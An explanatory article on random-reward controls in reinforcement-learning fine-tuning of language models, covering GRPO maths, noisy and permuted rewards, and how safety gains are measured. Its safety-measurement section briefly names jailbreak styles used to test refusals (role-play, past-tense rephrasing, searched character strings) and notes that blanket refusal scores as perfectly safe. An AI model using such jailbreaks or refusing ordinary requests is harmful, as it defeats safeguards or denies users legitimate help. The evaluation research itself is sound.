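# Random-reward controls in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: separating what the reward taught from what training did

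## Reinforcement learning from feedback, and the question a control answers

In a random-reward control, researchers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and then repeat the run with random scores. If the model changes in the same way both times, what the scores rewarded probably had little to do with the change. Interest in the method grew in 2025, after some models became better at mathematics when they were rewarded at random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this result as part of a paradox. The same doubt applies to safety. A model that refuses more harmful requests after training may have learned this from the reward, or the training may have changed it in ways that did not depend on the reward.

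A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then fine-tune it. In fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. The responses differ because the model samples tokens by chance. A scoring procedure gives each response a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The changed model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers from another source, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, and only the reward separates good responses from bad.

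### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of what people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which responses are better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022.

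Developers do not need the reward model when a computer can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its training set held about 30,000 prompts covering school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. A response earned a reward of 10 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise.

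A reward model only approximates human preferences, and automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to correct for the checkers' errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. These noisy rewards still carry information about the response, unlike a random reward. Safety is a harder case because it has no answer key. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for rewarding a model's confidence in its own responses, which requires no outside judge.

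### From rewards to an update

Researchers call the model under training the policy. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

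The gradient of the logarithm points towards parameters that would make the sampled response more likely, and the reward $r(x,y)$ scales the update. The expression does not depend on why a response earned its reward, so the same number from a coin toss would move the parameters just as far.

Raw rewards make a poor guide, because if every response earns something, the update pushes all of them up. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline and work with the advantage, which is how far a response's reward lies above or below that baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for tasks such as simulated robotics and video games, estimates the baseline with a learned value function. For language models this usually means a further network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024)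 removed that cost with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the first and fourth responses more probable and the other two less probable. It applies the same advantage to every token of a response, so a faulty step in a rewarded solution is reinforced as much as the sound steps. If only the first response had received a reward, its advantage would have been about 1.73 and that of each of the others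 about −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have produced no reward-driven update.

The calculation uses only the four numbers. If four coin tosses came up heads, tails, tails, heads, the advantages would be identical, and the model would move towards whatever the first and fourth responses happened to contain.

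Two further devices limit how far the model moves. The training program often takes several steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. PPO and GRPO track the difference with a ratio for each token, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio, $A$ for the advantage and $\varepsilon$ for a small threshold, they maximise

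$$\min\left(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$ in one round. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token starts at a probability of 0.10, there is no incentive to raise it above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. In the robotics tests of Schulman and colleagues, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this threshold and −0.39 with no limit of any kind. Clipping has almost no effect in a run that takes a single step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because all the ratios equal 1 on the first step after sampling. Its effects under random rewards are disputed.

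The other device is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, so that training for reward does not erase its other abilities. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and Shen and colleagues set it to 0.001. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty.

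### How researchers measure safety

The main figure reported is usually the defence success rate, the share of attack prompts to which a model gives no harmful answer. Shen and colleagues disguise 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals. These include role-play scripts, rephrasing the request in the past tense, and adding strings of characters that an automated search found effective. The researchers classify the responses by checking for opening phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". Separately, they have language models rate each response from 1 (a full refusal) to 10 (full compliance), and count a rating below 5 as a successful defence.

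The phrase list is crude and includes "Hello!" and "As an AI", so a model that started greeting its users would be scored as safer. This is a weakness in a study of what training did, because a change in style alone could change the score. Both scoring methods rank the same training method best, but their absolute levels differ, most of all for attacks built by gradient-based search.

A model that refuses everything has a perfect defence success rate, so researchers also count refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, one of six benchmarks in the safety suite of *Tulu 3*, mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that use similar vocabulary, for instance a violent word used figuratively. The suite averages the six scores, but only two of the benchmarks test compliance with harmless prompts, so the average still favours a model that refuses too readily.

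Researchers assess helpfulness, the remaining measure, with ordinary tests of mathematics, programming, general reasoning and conversation. The three measures trade off against each other. When Shen and colleagues weakened the KL penalty to a tenth of their usual setting, the defence success rate reached 99.7%, but scores fell by 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning and by 3.7 on a programming test. With the penalty at ten times the usual setting, the defence success rate was only 93.6%. The reward was the same throughout, so the six-point difference in measured safety came from a single coefficient of the optimizer.

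### The attribution problem

The 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* shows how hard it is to interpret a before-and-after comparison. During its RLVR stage, the model's average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5, and its score against one family of role-play jailbreaks fell from 69.7 to 62.0. The rewards in that stage covered mathematics and testable instructions, not safety. Practice at satisfying instructions may have made the model more compliant in general. Alternatively, any run of that length might have weakened its refusals, or another run with the same settings might have shown no drop. The scores are consistent with all three explanations, and a rise in safety would have been just as hard to interpret.

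A gain or loss over a training run combines the effect of the reward's content with those of at least five other factors, including the prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes random-reward runs that differed only in the breadth of their prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the outcome: a mathematics model improved when trained on mathematics problems, but when it was trained on general chat prompts, its score barely changed on one mathematics test and fell on another.

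The template around a prompt also affects the result. Mao and colleagues replaced mathematics questions with random tokens and again rewarded responses by coin toss. When they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The 68.5% is a best case and weak evidence about the typical run, but the difference between the two conditions is large, and the questions and rewards can't explain it because they were random in both.

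Practice on the model's own outputs can also affect its performance. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions. One sampled all the solutions from the starting model, and the other sampled new ones from the model as it changed. Both used the same rule for correctness, but the second method did clearly better on two benchmarks, with most of the gap appearing late in training.

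The optimizer's learning rate, clipping threshold and penalty also affect the outcome of training. *Tulu 3* reports that, with the reward unchanged, a higher learning rate on its 70-billion-parameter model could make the KL divergence explode early in the run and lower average scores.

The effect of chance can be very large. From one checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy, Mao and colleagues ran the same random-reward training eight times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points. A team that ran the experiment once could have reported a large gain or little to none. Saving many checkpoints and publishing the best one adds to the problem, since the highest of several fluctuating scores will tend to overstate the method's effect.

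To isolate the reward's content, one would like to know how the model would have scored after the same run without it. Content here means the part of a reward that depends on what the response says or does. Nobody can observe that outcome in the run that actually took place, but researchers can approximate it with a matched control, a second run that copies the first in everything except the content of the reward. Write $S$ for a score, averaged over several seeds. The change from start to finish then splits in two:

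$$S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{start}} = (S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{control}}) + (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{start}})$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of the content and the second estimates the effect of the procedure. Suppose a model's defence success rate rises from 80% to 92%, and the control reaches 88%. The content then accounts for only 4 of the 12 points, but a before-and-after comparison would have attributed all 12 to it. The control serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, where both groups go through the same routine but only one receives the active ingredient.

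Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, ran an unusually clean version of this comparison, using a design from animal learning. In the original experiment, one dog in a pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while the other received the same shocks but had a panel that did nothing. Schulz had two identical copies of a small language model play a two-turn game, answering A or B on each turn. The first copy was usually rewarded for answering B then A, and rarely otherwise. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Over eight pairs, the first copies answered B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and the second copies did so in 634. Since both copies in a pair received the same rewards, the difference must come from whether the rewards depended on the answers.

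That link also works indirectly, because once a reward favours certain answers, the model produces them more often and so gets more practice at them. Schulz then taught both copies a new task. The first copies learned it faster, and much of this advantage also appeared in a copy that had trained on their answers without rewards. A second experiment therefore gave both copies the same answers, fixed in advance. Most studies of language models let each run generate its own responses, so the effect they attribute to the reward's content includes the effect of this extra practice.

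Both copies received a small penalty whenever they opened with B. For the twins, this was the only consequence that depended on their answers, and it was enough to teach them to avoid opening with B. They answered A both times in 2,369 of their plays, compared with 23 for the copies whose rewards also depended on their answers.

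## What counts as a reward without content

A small leftover penalty was enough to teach Schulz's control copies a habit, so it matters exactly what a control removes. There are at least seven possible controls. The comparison here reuses the group of four responses with real rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, and therefore GRPO advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1.

### Seven candidate controls

The first candidate is no training at all, which is the before-and-after comparison. It removes the whole run along with the reward's content.

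A constant reward gives every response in a GRPO group an advantage of zero, so the reward drives no update. The KL penalty has no effect either, because the model has not moved from the reference model. The model stays where it was, apart from side effects of the optimizer such as weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. In PPO, the value function first has to learn the constant, and until it does, its errors act as advantages.

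An independent random reward is a number that a program draws for each response without using the prompt or the response. Mao and colleagues toss a fair coin, while *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* uses a uniform draw between 0 and 1. A Gaussian draw would also work. With groups of eight responses, all the coin tosses match in about one group in 128, whereas continuous draws almost never tie.

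To permute rewards, the program computes the real rewards for the four responses in a group, then reassigns them at random among those responses. The group still has two 1s and two 0s, with the same mean, standard deviation and set of advantages, so the shuffle removes only the link between each response and its reward.

The program can also shuffle rewards across prompts, so that a response to a hard problem may receive a reward earned on an easy one. This preserves the batch's overall success rate but not the rate for each prompt. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) does the same with labels from a teacher model, using a global shuffle that keeps the frequency of each label but breaks its connection to the item. Many shuffled labels still match the teacher's by chance, so the paper also builds a stricter control that agrees with the teacher on only half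 the items. For rewards, chance agreement is highest when nearly every response succeeds. If 90% of responses earn a 1, about 82% have the same reward after shuffling as before.

A fixed but arbitrary scoring function applies a rule unrelated to the task, such as computing a number from the characters of the response. Unlike a coin toss, it gives the same response the same score every time.

An inverted reward gives incorrect answers a higher reward than correct ones. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) inverts graded rewards by subtracting the real reward from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values. In the example, the advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1. As Mao and colleagues point out, computing this reward requires the correct answers, so the inverted reward has as much content as the real one, with the opposite sign.

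*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* studies models that see their past attempts and rewards in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. In that setting, the researchers could also delete the rewards, and they found that models improved about as much whether rewards were true, inverted, random or missing. Fine-tuning has no exact equivalent of deletion, because computing the update requires a numerical reward.

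Researchers often use "spurious reward" for any reward with little, no or negative correlation with the intended outcome. The term covers coin tosses, arbitrary rules and inverted rewards, although these affect a model very differently.

### Why independent random rewards cancel on average

Suppose a program draws the reward $r$ independently of the response $y$. The expected policy gradient then splits into a product:

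$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

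The expected gradient is therefore zero, whatever the average or the spread of the random rewards.

GRPO needs a slightly longer argument, since the advantage of each response depends on the rewards of the whole group. Write $S_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, so that the gradient estimate is $\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i S_i$. In the proof by Mao and colleagues, the responses stay fixed and only the rewards vary. The program draws every reward in the same way, so all the advantages have the same expected value. They also always sum to zero. Each advantage must then have an expected value of zero, and

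$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat g \mid y_1,\dots,y_G\right] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbb{E}[A_i]\,S_i = 0$$

This is stronger than the first result, because the updates cancel on average for each set of responses. For example, a fair coin might set the reward for each of two responses. If the first gets heads and the second gets tails, the update pushes the model towards the first response. The opposite outcome is equally likely and pushes the model just as hard towards the second.

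The proof covers only the raw gradient. Clipping, the KL penalty and the optimizer's rescaling of each step come afterwards, and they can leave a net update even when the raw gradients cancel.

### Swapping the verifier

A zero expected gradient describes a single step. Theorem 4.1 of Mao and colleagues covers a whole training run. Its condition is that each reward $R_t$ is a coin toss with a fixed probability of heads, independent of the prompt $X_t$, of the response, and of everything that happened earlier in training, $H_t$. Let $C_t$ record whether the response was correct. Then

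$$I(R_t;\, C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Somebody who saw the reward would be no better at guessing whether the response was right.

The second part of the theorem is that replacing the verifier, the program that decides which responses are correct, with any other verifier does not change the distribution of training trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states that the model and optimizer pass through. The result holds if no decision during training uses the verifier and if the starting checkpoint, the training procedure and the joint distribution of all the random draws stay the same.

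The proof uses a coupling, which compares two runs that share their random draws. The runs have different verifiers but start from the same parameters. Both pick the same first prompt, sample the same response, and get the same reward from the same coin flip. Every input to the first update is therefore identical, so the updated parameters are identical too. The same argument applies to every later step. Since the two runs coincide for any set of draws, their distributions match.

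When a coin toss sets the reward, a verifier that marked every right answer wrong would produce the same trained model. If accuracy rises in such a run, the reward can't have caused the rise by picking out correct answers. The same argument applies outside mathematics, since replacing a safety judge with one that preferred harmful responses wouldn't change a coin-toss run either.

Several common practices break the theorem's conditions. Dropping prompts that the model always solves uses the verifier, and so does stopping training when validation accuracy peaks. Choosing the best of $N$ finished runs also uses information about correctness. Mao and colleagues show that this choice can convey at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is three bits for eight runs. Even one bit can make a large difference to the reported score, because it is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one. The theorem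 also takes the checkpoint and settings as given, so if researchers earlier picked the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, the correct answers had already influenced the experiment.

### No information does not mean no effect

Both results allow the model to change. Someone who steps left or right by coin toss has an expected position of zero, but after 500 steps the root-mean-square distance from the start is about 22 steps. A training run is like one such walk. Random updates cancel out across all possible runs, but a researcher observes only a few of them.

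Even the average over all runs can shift, because behaviour does not change in proportion to the parameters. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt with probability 88%, the value of the logistic function at 2. A step of +1 raises the probability to 95% and a step of −1 lowers it to 73%, so the average falls to 84% even though the average step is zero. For a model that started at 12%, the same two steps would raise the average to 16%.

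For a smooth measure of behaviour $f$ and a small learning rate $\eta$, Mao and colleagues give the general form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta + \eta \hat g) - f(\theta)\right] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\; C(\theta)\right)$$

Here $\nabla^2 f$ is the curvature of the measure, and $C$ is the covariance of the random gradients, which describes their size and typical directions. The result can be positive or negative. $C$ depends on what the model writes in response to the training prompts, so random rewards on mathematics problems push the model in different directions from random rewards on chat prompts. The formula is only a guide, because it describes one small step and doesn't apply directly to accuracy scores that depend on the model's single most likely answer, which change in jumps. Some of Mao and colleagues' coin-toss runs gained tens of points,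 which shows that the effect can be large.

### Permuted rewards and fixed rules as hard cases

Permuting rewards within a group also gives an expected gradient of zero under GRPO, since each advantage is equally likely to be assigned to each response. But Theorem 4.1 does not apply, because the program must run the verifier to count the successful responses. A verifier that accepted everything would give all responses in a group the same reward, which would stop the training.

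Prompt difficulty therefore still affects how much the model learns from each prompt. With groups of eight, fewer than 1% of groups tie if the model solves the problem half the time, compared with 43% if it solves it 90% of the time and 92% if it solves it 99% of the time. Like the real run, the permuted run gets most of its updates from problems of middling difficulty. Difficulty also affects the size of those updates. When one response in eight succeeds, one advantage is +2.65 and the other seven are −0.38, and the permutation assigns the large one at random. Preserving these effects is useful for isolating the link between a response and its reward, but ruling out any use of the answer key requires rewards set by coin tosses.

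The cancellation also relies on subtracting the group's own mean. With the plain policy gradient, or with a baseline that depends only on the prompt, each response has a $1/G$ chance of getting its own reward back. Otherwise it gets the reward of an unrelated response, which contributes nothing on average. The expected gradient is then $1/G$ of the real one, or a quarter with groups of four. Shuffling across a batch of 512 responses would reduce this fraction to 1/512.

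A fixed rule makes no use of the verifier, so swapping verifiers changes nothing, but it pushes the model in a consistent direction. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that reward errors leave the expected gradient unchanged if they average zero and are independent of the model's behaviour. The variance these errors add shrinks as the number of sampled trajectories grows. They also prove that an error that is a fixed function of the behaviour adds its own gradient, which remains however many trajectories are averaged. In a control that uses an arbitrary rule and no real reward, this added gradient is the only one.

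How much the model learns from such a rule depends on whether the same features recur. A score computed from every character of a long solution will almost never meet the same solution twice, so it behaves much like a coin toss. But a stock one-sentence refusal recurs word for word and would earn the same score each time, so the rule would train the model to refuse more or less often. In a safety experiment, this would distort the behaviour under study. Rules about general features such as length are even easier to learn.

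Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on a rule of this kind. The rule gave 0.025 for each use of one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1, and never checked the model's answers. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, then fell later when the model began revisiting its own reasoning until it ran out of room to answer. The researchers had taken the phrases from the outputs of a model trained on correct answers, so their choice of rule still introduced information about what works.

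The table sets out how the seven controls compare under GRPO.

| Control | Expected reward gradient is zero | Swapping the verifier changes nothing | What the score still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Yes (no updates) | Yes | Nothing |
| Constant reward | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Independent random reward | Yes | Yes | Chance |
| Permuted within a group | Yes | No | Chance, and successes per prompt |
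| Permuted across prompts | Yes | No | Chance, and successes in the batch |
| Fixed arbitrary function | No | Yes | The response |
| Inverted reward | No | No | Correctness, reversed |

### Random rewards and noisy rewards

A noisy reward is a real reward with errors, and even a high error rate can leave plenty to learn from. A convenient measure of the remaining signal is $J$, the share of correct responses that earn the reward (the true-positive rate) minus the share of incorrect responses that do (the false-positive rate). A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that rewards incorrect responses more often than correct ones has a negative $J$. A reward assigned by coin flip has $J = 0$, even if the coin comes up heads 90% of the time, because correct and incorrect responses earn it at the same rate.

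Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what $J$ does to GRPO. In their model, the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer to some prompt and $\eta$ the learning rate, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\left[p(1-p)\right]^2$$

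Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether errors become rarer or more common. The size of $J$ affects the speed (the paper's slogan is "rate, not fate"), so with $J = 0.5$, training should take roughly twice as long but end in the same place.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model of the same family, to write Python programs. They flipped the results of the automatic tests at chosen rates, used groups of eight and no KL penalty, and repeated each condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems. After two passes through the data, the results were as follows.

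| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The row with $J = 0$ is a random-reward control, because flipping a test result at random half the time makes the reward a fair coin toss. Training with this reward gained 0.6 points, compared with 8 points for perfect rewards, so about 7.4 of those 8 points came from the reward's content.

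The results support the prediction about the sign of $J$ better than the one about the final outcome. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open where they would have ended. $J$ also doesn't fully determine the speed of learning. At $J = 0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were rejected successes but only 14.6% when all were accepted failures. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly steep for such a small value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to write responses over the length limit, which automatically scored zero and would have lowered the effective $J$ further.

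With a KL penalty, however, noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning, as El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Noise weakens the learning signal but not the penalty's pull towards the reference model, so the two balance closer to the starting point. Rad and colleagues find the same when they add the penalty to their equation. At $J = 0$ the balance point is the reference model itself, so a strong KL penalty can make random rewards look harmless.

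Lv and colleagues found that a model can learn even when many of its rewards are wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty, and flipped some of the rewards. With 40% flipped, accuracy peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with none flipped. They conclude that wrong answers often contain sound reasoning that is worth rewarding. That may help explain why accuracy fell so little, but the model could have learned without it. With 40% of rewards flipped, a correct answer still earned the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, so $J$ was 0.2. The experiment is therefore not evidence that models learn from random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasoned less well to begin with, tolerated the noise much less.

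When Lv and colleagues flipped half the rewards, training collapsed. They describe this reward as entirely random, but they flipped the rewards of all four responses to a question together. Correct and incorrect responses to the same question therefore always received opposite rewards, and chance decided only which kind got the higher one. The expected gradient is still zero, but whenever a question had both kinds of response, the update pushed the model towards either the correct or the incorrect ones, and a different verifier would have changed that update. Rad and colleagues flipped each reward separately, and their model stayed close to its starting accuracy. The two studies also used different models, tasks and algorithms, so the method of flipping may be only part of the reason their results differ.

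Reward dithering deliberately adds noise to a real reward. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small zero-mean random number, Gaussian or uniform, to each reward to avoid the stalls that occur when all the responses in a group earn the same reward. On average, the method matched ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps and did 4% better after similar training time.

Dithering adds small random noise to each reward, and its effect depends on whether the responses in a group differ in correctness. When some are right and others wrong, the real difference of 1 is much larger than the noise. When all four are right, the noise alone determines the advantages. The rewards might be 1.01, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.01, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as if two responses had failed. Wei and colleagues attribute the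 improvement to smoother gradients, but some of it could come from training on pure noise in tied groups. A run with noise added only to the mixed groups would help separate the two explanations.

The same effect complicates a control in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026). The main reward is 1 if a response agrees with the majority answer and −1 otherwise, and a bonus or deduction of at most 0.05 favours certain patterns of reasoning. The control replaces the score for these patterns with a random one. In a unanimous group, the small weight of the bonus cancels out, as Gwak and Ritter note, so the random score supplies the entire advantage at full strength. In other groups, the majority reward still dominates. The control can therefore test whether the bonus has useful content, but not whether the whole reward does.

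## What has to be matched between the real run and the control

Gwak and Ritter's control shows that the size of a random reward poorly predicts the size of its effect. A researcher who wants a control of "matched magnitude" could match the rewards themselves, the advantages that the algorithm computes from them, the optimizer's steps, or the distance between the final model and the starting one. Matching one of these often leaves another several times too large or too small.

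### How the algorithm changes the scale of a reward

In a plain policy gradient, doubling every reward doubles the update. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer, so a coin toss worth 1 point would produce updates about a tenth as large. If the algorithm subtracts a baseline, only the spread of the rewards matters, and random rewards of 100 or 101 have the same effect as rewards of 0 or 1. Without a baseline, rewards of 100 or 101 multiply every sampled gradient by about 100, which makes each update far larger even though the updates still cancel on average.

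GRPO removes the scale of the rewards when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so rewards of 10 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Some variants skip this division. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained models to write summaries with one such variant, Dr.GRPO, in which the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean and therefore keeps the scale. Their rewards came from a reward model, whose scores can vary widely for one prompt and very little for another. Random numbers with a single fixed spread would match the spread of these rewards only on average.

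With a KL penalty, the scale of the reward also affects how strongly the penalty counts. If every reward doubles while the coefficient $\beta$ stays the same, the objective becomes

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

The 2 in front does not change which policy is best, so doubling the reward gives the same best policy as halving the penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* expresses this trade-off in its objective by dividing the reward by a constant and giving the KL divergence a weight of 1. Two runs with the same $\beta$ therefore have equally strong penalties only if their rewards have the same scale. GRPO is an exception because it removes the scale of the rewards before weighing them against the penalty.

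### Groups that give no update

GRPO cannot rescale a group whose rewards are all equal. Such uninformative groups are common when a model already behaves safely most of the time. Suppose the model gives a safe answer with probability 95%, independently for each response, and earns 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The probability that all eight responses in a group earn the same reward is then the first of these numbers, while the second is the probability for fair coin tosses:

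$$0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.663 \qquad\qquad 0.5^8 + 0.5^8 \approx 0.008$$

In the real run, 66.3% of groups give no reward-driven update, compared with 0.8% in the coin-toss run. The control therefore gets reward-driven updates from about 2.9 times as many groups (99.2% against 33.7%). If the real run's safe rate were 99%, the ratio would be almost 13.

The groups that do give an update also differ, as the next table shows for groups of eight and a safe rate of 95%.

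| | Real reward | Fair coin | Real rewards permuted within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with equal rewards | 66.3% | 0.8% | 66.3% |
| Mean squared advantage | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Mean absolute advantage | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Share of informative groups where one response differs from the other seven | 83% | 6% | 83% |

Under the real reward, a typical informative group has one unsafe response and seven safe ones, and most of the update is a strong push away from the unsafe one. Coin tosses usually split the group more evenly. The choice of measure also matters, because the coin-toss advantages are too large by a factor of 2.9 in mean square and almost four in mean absolute value.

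Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, show how much uninformative groups can affect accuracy. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on simple arithmetic problems, using groups of four and advantages normalised as in GRPO. In one run, 69% of the 800 groups had the same reward for every response. Average accuracy over seven seeds rose only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7% in the same number of steps. Larger groups also provide more responses to learn from, so fewer ties may not explain the whole gain. But when the researchers kept groups of four and gave every correct response an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, even in tied groups, accuracy rose to 73.8%. The reward was the same in all these runs. If a control differs this much from the real run in how many groups it learns from, we can learn little about the effect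 of the reward's content by comparing them.

A biased coin that comes up heads 95% of the time would be a better match than a fair one, but it would still produce too few ties because prompts differ in difficulty. If the model is always safe on half the prompts and safe 90% of the time on the rest, its average is still 95%, but 71.5% of groups tie. Nie and colleagues prove that such variation between prompts can only add ties, so the biased coin's tie rate of 66.3% is a minimum. In their experiment, a uniform success rate of 25% would have produced 32% ties, less than half of what they observed.

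The safe rate also changes during training. As it rises from 80% to 95%, the share of informative groups in the real run falls from 83% to 34%. In a coin-toss control the share stays at 99%, so the control keeps changing the model just as much after the real run has slowed down.

### Why permuting the rewards helps

Permuting the real rewards within each group removes the mismatch, because tied groups stay tied and every other group keeps the same set of advantages. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a similar control for a model that generates training programs. Each program's reward depends on how its gradient relates to recent changes in the parameters of the model being trained. Shuffling the rewards among the programs in a batch made the results much worse, even though the distribution of rewards stayed the same.

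The match is exact only while both models behave alike. If the real run raises the safe rate to 99% and the permuted run leaves it at 95%, the permuted run will have more than four times as many informative groups. One remedy is to save the rewards that each prompt earned in the real run and assign them in random order to the control's responses to the same prompt at the same step. This resembles Schulz's paired design, in which the second model received the first one's rewards. The random order is essential because two runs with the same seed produce identical responses at the first step, so an unshuffled list would be the real reward.

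Permuting rewards within groups is the wrong control for an algorithm with fixed advantages of +1 and −1. If all eight responses in a group are unsafe, each gets −1 however the rewards are permuted, so the control makes the same update as the real run. Assigning +1 or −1 to each response independently at random, with the probability of +1 equal to the model's safe rate, avoids this problem.

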